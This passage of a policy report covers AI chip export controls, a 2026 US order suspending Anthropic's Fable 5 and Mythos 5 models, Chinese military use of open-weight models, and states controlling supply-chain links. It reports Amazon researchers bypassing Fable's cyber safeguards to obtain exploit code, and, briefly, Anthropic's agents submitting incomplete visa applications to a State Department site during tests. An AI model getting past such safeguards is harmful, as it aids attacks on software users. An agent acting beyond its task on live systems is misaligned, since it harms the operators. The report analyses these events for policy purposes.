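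The strongest objection to the controls is that they help Chinese chipmakers by removing their best competitor. Investors seem to agree, since shares in Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics chips, rose 500% on their first day of trading in December 2025. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese government was already pursuing self-reliance, so the controls may have sped up a policy that would have continued without them. Chinese output is also small. In the forecast that Moolenaar cited, Huawei's partner SMIC would make about 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. Applications for 3.4 million American chips in six months also suggest a large shortage, although they may overstate it, since some buyers appear in both Nvidia's and AMD's requests.

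American chipmakers also argue that the controls weaken the technological lead they are meant to protect. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024) puts overseas markets at 75% of American semiconductor sales and argues that this revenue pays for research. This argument is stronger for companies with few other customers for a product than for Nvidia. Nvidia's sales kept growing without much of the Chinese market because American cloud companies bought so many chips.

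Trump justified selling the H200 by arguing that Chinese companies would buy it instead of Huawei's chips. That claim has not been tested yet, because so few H200s reached China before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

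## Can a government decide who may use a finished AI model?

The US government has done so once, for 18 days, when a Commerce Department order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. The department could act quickly because people could run the models only through Anthropic and its cloud partners. The department's legal authority was doubtful, and it dropped the order a week after a customer sued. A government does not have comparable control over a model whose weights anyone can download.

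### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyber attack. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

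Researchers at Amazon, which part-owns Anthropic and rents it computers, got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that had exposed minor, already known flaws.

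The letter from Commerce arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It took effect at once and required a licence for access by any foreigner anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, exempting certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. The more dangerous model therefore returned first, to a few users, while Fable, the public version, remained unavailable. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the organisations he approved were American. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned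 the next day.

To get this result, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. He added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so. The ban lasted less than three weeks, but these commitments have no announced end date and give officials a say in how the company secures future models.

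It is hard to judge whether the danger justified the ban. When Anthropic tried the Amazon technique on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the ban kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, Commerce's export control office, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce body, was responsible for such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true only if officials were worried about something besides the Amazon report, or if CAISI changed its view during the talks.

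### The letter and its legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. It had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal affairs site.

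Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence, does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had not gone through interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that models this good at hacking could plausibly interest such users. But it knows of no precedent for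 using these grounds against every foreign person in every country, a group that here included Canadians working in California.

### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have counted as the export: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of the model.

Export law fits weights best, because they are the technology itself and someone can copy them onto a disk. But Fable's weights never left the servers. A control on them would have let a customer in Paris keep using the model and would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who were needed to fix the bypass.

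A model's answers fit the export regulations less neatly. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled goods, so instructions for a cyber weapon might count. This theory comes closest to what officials feared, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers, which Anthropic's classifiers already tried to do. To ban all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have to show that the classifiers did not work well enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the two models but no particular outputs.

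Export law treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but someone who uses a model by typing a question and reading the reply never sees the weights or the code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that export controls do not cover cloud services, and that advice was still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The bill to give BIS power over remote access had passed only the House of Representatives, in January 2026.

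The best argument for Commerce is distillation, in which someone puts an enormous number of questions to a model and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can do this, laboriously, yet under the regulations giving a foreigner in the United States the running version is not an export. This is a good answer on the law as written but a weaker one to the security concern, since a rival could gain a lot from distilling a frontier model.

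The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary control on any model with specified capabilities. Every developer would then know the threshold, and Commerce could less easily single out one company.

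Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little reason to rule on them. Commerce could therefore use such controls again. They have worked once, and no developer can be sure they are unlawful.

### Controls on weights, and the models that escape

The Biden administration had tried to control model weights. The rule it published in January 2025, better known for its worldwide limits on chips, also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That much computation would take 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips a little over three months at 40% of their top speed. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export such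 weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and promised a replacement, according to WilmerHale. Harvard Law Review notes that dropping the rule also removed the category under which Commerce might have listed Fable a year later.

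A threshold based on the computing used in training lets a company know in advance whether it applies. But a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model with less computing.

Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* confirms that the 2025 rule left out open-weight models. The export regulations also exempt software already in wide circulation. Even without these exemptions, a government would have trouble enforcing a control on models people had already downloaded. Commerce could perhaps stop an American company from publishing weights, but the strongest open models now come from China.

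How much this matters depends on how good those models are. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026:

| Test of hacking ability | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model could run any code it chose on the target | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated company network with 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
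| Complete break-ins to that network, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help than these results suggest. Commerce can evidently still withhold capabilities that open models lack. But the gap is narrowing, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A ban on a closed model probably gives the government imposing it months rather than years before open models catch up.

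### Review before release

President Trump had set up a gentler procedure ten days before the ban. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June invites developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That draft reportedly had a 90-day review period.

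The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, has the central role. Its director uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body in the Department of Homeland Security, design the procedure together. Developers may also work with officials to choose the partners who get a model early, which involves the government in choosing customers.

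Taking part is voluntary, but the sentence that rules out compulsory licences applies only to the section on model review. Another section preserves every power that departments already have by law, including Commerce's export powers. When asked in July what would happen if a laboratory did not come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

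OpenAI showed officials what its GPT-5.6 models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It announced this on 26 June, when Fable was still off. The new review framework was not due until the start of August, so OpenAI acted before there was a set procedure to follow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, but it had also just seen Commerce act against a competitor.

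*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on safety measures they had not made public, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Outsiders cannot tell whether these measures bind the companies or how involved the military was in them.

The accord that Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September is public but voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to set up internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, work with outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams and judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported on 4 December, in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), that the companies had promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the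 year. The committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and none of the reported terms lets an official stop a release.

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton describes the government as "the cop on the beat", but so far his group can only advise. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the Force is considering whether to make developers report incidents. As an example of an incident, Clayton said that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa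 applications through a State Department website during tests.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and lawsuits that involve AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force, which includes FBI representatives, enforces existing laws and has no new power over the release of models.

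### How much say the armed forces have

| Measure | Does it bind the developer? | Who holds it | Military or intelligence role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive of 12 June | Yes, until Commerce withdrew it on 30 June | Commerce | No formal approval needed |
| Anthropic's undertakings of 30 June | In effect, because Commerce can restore the controls | Commerce | Unspecified national security agencies may test models |
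| Executive Order 14409 | No | Treasury, NSA and Homeland Security | NSA decides which models qualify |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No published order | Not stated | Not disclosed |
| Unpublished safety measures | Unknown | White House | Unknown |
| Accord of 29 September | No | The companies, with a committee to check them | None reported |
| Super Intelligence Force | No, it makes recommendations | Director of national intelligence | An intelligence official leads it |

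Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June ban as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic, but his department did not need to approve it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) says the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, were probably also involved. This is an inference, because much of the story remains classified or disputed.

The NSA's position under the executive order is awkward because the agency also uses these models. It was reportedly using Mythos by early June to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Chatham House says Anthropic's engineers helped. An agency that breaks into foreign computers gains from seeing a powerful hacking model a month before other organisations can use it to repair their systems. To deal with this, the order makes access subject to "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure, but officials must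 work out what those are.

The Cairo Review describes the sequence as soft nationalisation by improvisation, in which each crisis leaves officials with more influence over releases. The events of June fit this description, since Commerce gained promises it had not had before. The accord fits less well because it leaves the checking to the companies. Amazon's role also complicates the idea of growing state control, because Amazon is a cloud company with its own AI business and it raised the alarm about a developer that rents its computers. The Cairo Review suggests that such companies may become regulators of a kind.

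Few people defend the present arrangement. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has neither a standard way to assess a model's risks nor remedies proportionate to them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with clear technical standards. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler called the June restrictions a step towards government-wide standards. But Kessler also told Congress that more regulation does not mean more security. Foreign customers worry that Washington can cut them off without notice. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) replies that the order may have been a mistake but was not aimed at Europe or any other ally. That may be true of the motive, but European users still lost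 access to Fable.

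## How far does China direct its AI producers for military ends?

The Chinese government has wider legal powers over its AI companies than the US government has over its own. But China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), seems to get AI models by downloading them or paying a small firm to install them. There is little public evidence that the PLA decides what DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other leading developer trains. Civilian ministries and Communist Party bodies hold most of the powers over these companies, although the party also commands the PLA.

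### The policy and the two laws behind it

China's military-civil fusion policy does not by itself oblige companies to do anything. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the policy mainly brings civilian technology and competition into a defence industry that state-owned companies have long dominated. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, though their goals seem unchanged.

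Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help, and Article 5 includes military intelligence among those agencies. Anyone who obstructs their work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. A Chinese developer could hardly refuse a request for a foreign customer's stored queries. The law is a weaker basis for ordering a developer to build a targeting system, because that is weapons development rather than intelligence work.

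The law also requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of people and organisations, and the foreign ministry says Beijing has never asked a company to collect or store data illegally. Outsiders cannot easily check the ministry's claim, because under Article 7 anyone who helps the agencies must keep the work secret.

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the Defense Production Act. When the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat, the Standing Committee of the legislature can order full or partial mobilisation. The government may then requisition civilian resources if its own reserves run short, and data centres would be an obvious target. Owners must hand over what is requisitioned, and the government must return what it can and compensate them for losses. In peacetime the law mostly provides for preparation,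 such as surveys of what firms could supply. The civilian cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, lead this work together. China has never ordered a national mobilisation under the law, so nobody knows how well it would work on an AI company.

### Party committees, golden shares and public money

China's Company Law requires companies to support the activities of Communist Party organisations on their premises. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee's formal task is to promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law. The existence of a committee is therefore weak evidence of who decides what a company's models are for.

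China's golden shares give officials a role inside specific companies, as the American golden share does at U.S. Steel. In 2021 a fund linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. But the main known purpose of these holdings is to supervise online content.

Public money reaches further down the supply chain. The third phase of the national chip fund, in which the finance ministry is the largest investor, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups and a national network to pool computing power, but it credits private firms with most of the industry's progress and considers some state support wasteful, including the allocation of AI chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House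 committee on China, says that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers survive heavy losses. This support gives officials influence over the developers, but it does not necessarily mean that officials assign them military work.

### Orders on chips, staff, takeovers and minerals

In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for China, and told data centres with state funding to use domestic processors. These instructions help explain why so few of the Nvidia chips that Washington approved for sale reached China. They suit an army that wants hardware no foreign government can withhold, but they leave developers with weaker chips.

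News organisations also reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, and that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began to review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which gives Beijing power over foreign companies. In April 2025 the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 18 required export licences for seven of them and for related products, including magnets. Announcement No. 61, in October, extended the controls to goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. The ministry said it would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, and would decide case by case on materials for advanced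 chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

The October rule closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States, but kept the April licences. The two announcements give the commerce ministry, a civilian body, a way to disrupt arms makers and chip factories abroad, but they do not compel Chinese developers to work for the PLA.

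### What the PLA's contracts show

The PLA publishes notices of many of its unclassified purchases. McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They found 1,560 winners and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least twice. Of these, 243, or 72%, were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership.

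QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a repost of an article from The Diplomat, concludes from this and similar evidence that private firms do most of the delivering. However, in CSET's figures for the repeat winners, state-owned companies received $242.9 million in contracts with a published price, compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for universities and research institutes. Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of these suppliers but received about a quarter of the money. Their average contract was worth about $170,000, against $747,000 for a state-owned company.

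Some of the vendors are also closer to the state than the label suggests. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and one for a decision-support system. It belonged to the AI company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were behind the group that took it over. The US government put iFlytek on its Entity List in 2019 over the company's role in surveillance. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say about their ownership, and expect that many vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

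The sample also leaves out classified contracts and some notices from early 2023, and it counts anything that supports AI or autonomy, from language models to virtual reality. About a quarter of the notices give no price. The prices in the rest total $535.5 million over two years, which is less than the combined ceilings of three of the Pentagon's agreements with AI developers. Actual Chinese spending must be much higher.

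Civilian universities also supply military AI. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public contracts for it in 2023 and 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors with weapons. These contracts are good evidence that military-civil fusion brings civilian researchers into weapons work, but they do not show whether the university could have declined them.

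A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. They think the PLA made the requests detailed to attract commercial firms that had not worked with it before. This evidence suggests that the PLA is experimenting widely and has to advertise for much of what it wants.

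### How the PLA uses DeepSeek and other open-weight models

In some requests, the PLA names the model it wants. McFaul and Bresnick describe several such requests from 2025 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises others from the House report.

| Date of request | What the PLA wanted | Models named | Reported by |
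|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to adapt on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared research | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
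| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |

A request shows what a unit wanted, which may differ from what it received or used. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot show how much the PLA uses American chips, although there have been hundreds of requests for them since 2023. Nvidia told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand products would not enable anything new, according to BusinessWorld.

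The numbers are also small beside the PLA's total purchasing. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of notices calling for DeepSeek over six months on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day. Private firms won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company in a coal-mining region that installs systems on Huawei processors. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military contracts for a year for submitting false documents in a bid.

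Military researchers disagree about how useful these models are. Cheung and Lau cite Chinese papers that praise DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and could help small units where an enemy jams communications. Experts at the army's artillery academy warn that the large R1 model will not fit on small drones, and that the smaller V3 reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

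DeepSeek may have had no part in any of this. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) explains this mainly as a commercial and industrial strategy, because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to more use. The PLA benefits as any other user does. One request in the House report required four Chinese model families to run entirely on a military network without internet access. On such a network, the PLA can use the models with much of the freedom that the Pentagon failed to get from Anthropic, and it doesn't have to negotiate for it.

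A developer's licence does little to prevent military use. DeepSeek's original licence for V3, from December 2024, forbade military use "in any way", but the company released R1 a month later under a standard licence with no such limit.

The PLA's use of a model is therefore weak evidence that the PLA directs the model's developer. Chinese military researchers have reportedly also used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*), and nobody concludes from this that the PLA directs those companies.

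### What American officials allege, and the replies

American officials have claimed more than the purchasing records show. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in records of the PLA and its suppliers, and said the company had also provided services to military research institutes. Only the claim about services, if true, would show that DeepSeek itself cooperated.

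The House committees allege that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed.

American officials also suspect hackers used Zhipu's models, among others, to break into US government networks, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, which relays a CNN investigation. Anyone can download these models, so the suspicion would not implicate the company even if correct.

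Zhipu says its inclusion on the US Entity List is baseless. Alibaba has denied being a Chinese military company, and said a White House memo accusing it of helping the PLA against American targets was false. When Reuters investigated military uses of DeepSeek in 2025, Huawei declined to comment. China's defence ministry, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the state arms maker Norinco did not reply, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Beijing generally answers such accusations by saying that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies.

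### Huawei and SMIC: how sanctions created a protected customer

Huawei, which says its employees own it, designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. TSMC made Huawei's most advanced processors until 2020, when the US government used its foreign direct product rule to cut off that supply. This left Huawei dependent on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

State funds were already paying for SMIC's expansion. In 2020 the national chip fund and a Shanghai city fund agreed to put $2.25 billion into the subsidiary that runs its most advanced factory. SMIC's own share of the subsidiary fell to 38.5%. That December, Washington restricted sales to SMIC as well, citing links to China's military industry. SMIC had said it made chips only for civilian customers and had no relationship with the military.

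The sanctions gave Huawei a reason to help SMIC improve, and gave SMIC a large customer that could not buy elsewhere. By 2023 SMIC was making Huawei phone processors with circuits that many experts had thought its older machines could not produce. Military demand now adds to this protected market. Cheung and Lau report that 100 Trust's Huawei-based hardware has brought it defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. Cheung also told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm the trend, but found PLA-linked organisations that wanted or used Huawei chips.

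Estimates of output vary widely. The American forecast for 2025 was about 200,000 Ascend chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. The estimates are hard to compare partly because each 910C combines two processors, so counting processors gives twice the number of finished chips. Huawei also had a stock of processors that TSMC had made for another Chinese company, apparently without knowing they would go to Huawei. Huawei's sales in those years therefore overstate what SMIC can produce by itself.

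On paper, Huawei's 910C chip is about four-fifths as fast as Nvidia's H100. If Huawei met its target of 600,000 910Cs, they would equal about 480,000 H100s, nearly half of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. This would still be only a few per cent of Nvidia's output, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. A US congressional commission lists continuing Chinese weaknesses in processors, memory, chipmaking machines and software, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

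The shortage probably hurts developers more than it directly hurts the PLA. A PLA unit that asks for sixteen H100s could manage with a tiny part of Huawei's production if it had priority, while a laboratory training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips. But the PLA also depends on those laboratories for better models, so the shortage would affect it later.

### Can the army have whatever it wants?

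Many American analysts think the Chinese state's formal power over companies settles this question. CNAS (2026), for example, warns of "state instrumentalization", in which the Communist Party directly uses Chinese AI systems for its own ends. On this view, it doesn't matter that DeepSeek is private or that its army contracts are hard to find, because the party could demand its help at any time. The intelligence and mobilisation laws support this view, and so does the lack of any known case in which a leading Chinese developer publicly refused the army, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

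The Cairo Review argues that in China, too, compulsion could drive away a laboratory's best researchers and leave it behind its rivals, so Beijing will probably steer the companies through chips, standards and purchasing. In a crisis, the essay argues, Beijing would probably tighten licences, demand access and take more control of computing power before it seized a company. According to the essay, there is no evidence that Chinese laboratories have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. The essay predates the House committees' account of the visits to Zhipu, but those visits do not prove deep involvement.

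Weak incentives and a troubled bureaucracy also limit the army. A $170,000 contract means little to Alibaba, though small firms may want it because registered suppliers can get subsidies and access to unadvertised work. According to the QOSHE article, a purge has removed more than 100 senior officers, many of them over corruption in procurement. The ban on 100 Trust shows that even a supplier cleared for classified work may make promises it cannot substantiate.

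Both views are partly right, because they concern different demands. The state could almost certainly obtain a company's existing models, its data or time on its computers. It is much less certain that it could order researchers to produce a better model than they would have made anyway. The power to obtain what companies already have has mattered little so far, because the models were free to download. It would matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work. According to the House report, some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

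### How China's powers compare with those of the United States

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Can the state put military orders first? | Yes, by requisition after a mobilisation order; informal pressure at any time | Yes, in peacetime too, under the Defense Production Act |
| Must companies help intelligence agencies? | A general duty, which includes military intelligence | Only under particular laws, often with a court's involvement |
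| What does the state own? | Large stakes in chipmaking and small special shares in some internet firms | A passive stake in Intel; no announced stake in a frontier developer |
| What can it deny to foreigners? | Rare earths and related products | Chips, chipmaking equipment and, for 18 days, two AI models |
| Can it keep skilled staff? | Reported limits on travel | It has no general power to stop them leaving |
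| Can a company challenge it in court? | Courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defence | Yes; Anthropic sued under two laws and won under one |
| How does the army get frontier models? | Mainly open weights and small installers, on public evidence | Agreements with developers and cloud companies |

China and the United States differ most in a company's ability to refuse military demands. Anthropic could publicly refuse the Pentagon's terms and then challenge its exclusion in court. A Chinese developer could object privately or work slowly, but China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state in defence.

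The US armed forces nevertheless have closer documented ties with frontier developers than the PLA does, including the agreements for classified networks. Comparable Chinese agreements may exist in secret. The published Chinese agreements are mostly with companies that install other developers' models, and those companies cannot give the PLA early access to a new model or a say in how a laboratory trains it.

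## What can states that hold single links of the chain do?

A state that holds one link of the AI supply chain can block its exports, pay to keep it in the country, or gain a say in the company that runs it. None of these measures gives the state a frontier model. The Netherlands and Taiwan host companies that the whole industry depends on, and Japan is spending heavily to create one. Britain and France have bought smaller businesses that their own armed forces need.

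| State | Company and link | Main method | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, chipmaking machines | Export licences | Trade minister |
| Taiwan | TSMC, chip factories | Limits on moving technology abroad | Civilian ministries |
| Japan | Rapidus, a new chip factory | Subsidies and shares with a veto | Economy ministry |
| United Kingdom | Octric, a military chip plant | Full ownership | Defence ministry |
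| France | Atos's supercomputers; Mistral's models | Purchase of the business; a supply agreement | Finance ministry; armed forces ministry |

Defence ministries are in charge only where the asset is small or the state is simply a customer.

### Dutch and Taiwanese limits on what leaves the country

ASML has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has not allowed it. Since September 2023 the company has also needed a Dutch licence to export the more advanced models of its previous generation, deep-ultraviolet machines. The United States then claimed authority over sales of two older models to certain Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licence for those two models, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. The Netherlands regained formal control over these exports, but its rule closely followed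 American policy. The policy is expensive for ASML, which made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024.

Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC and has a seat on its board, but it relies more on law than on its shares. TSMC needs government approval for large investments abroad, and its foreign factories must stay at least one generation of technology behind those at home. Officials have talked of widening the gap to two generations. Taiwanese law also protects a list of key technologies, including advanced chip processes, and anyone who passes secrets about them to a foreign power can go to prison for up to 12 years.

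The United States wants more of this production on its own soil. TSMC raised its planned American investment to $165 billion in March 2025. That September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that half of the chips the United States needs should be made there. Taiwan's vice-premier said her government would not agree to such a split. A trade agreement in January 2026 lowered American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, and their government was to provide up to $250 billion in credit guarantees.

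Many Taiwanese regard TSMC as a "silicon shield" because other countries would suffer badly if China attacked the island. Every advanced factory in Arizona weakens that protection a little. The one-generation rule slows the loss of the newest technology, but it doesn't stop older production from moving.

### State owners in Britain, France and Japan

In September 2024 the British defence ministry bought a factory at Newton Aycliffe, in north-east England, from the American company Coherent for £20 million and renamed it Octric Semiconductors UK. According to the ministry, the factory is the only secure site in Britain that can make gallium arsenide chips, which are used in fighter aircraft and other military equipment but are not AI processors. The purchase kept a specialised supplier in business when its commercial prospects were poor, much as the US government in 1940 paid for factories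 that private firms did not want to own.

France decided to buy a computing business for a similar reason. The IT company Atos built the supercomputers that France uses to simulate nuclear explosions, but it had serious debt problems. In July 2025 Atos agreed to sell its advanced computing business to the French state for up to €410 million, of which €110 million depends on later results. Atos expected the sale to close in 2026.

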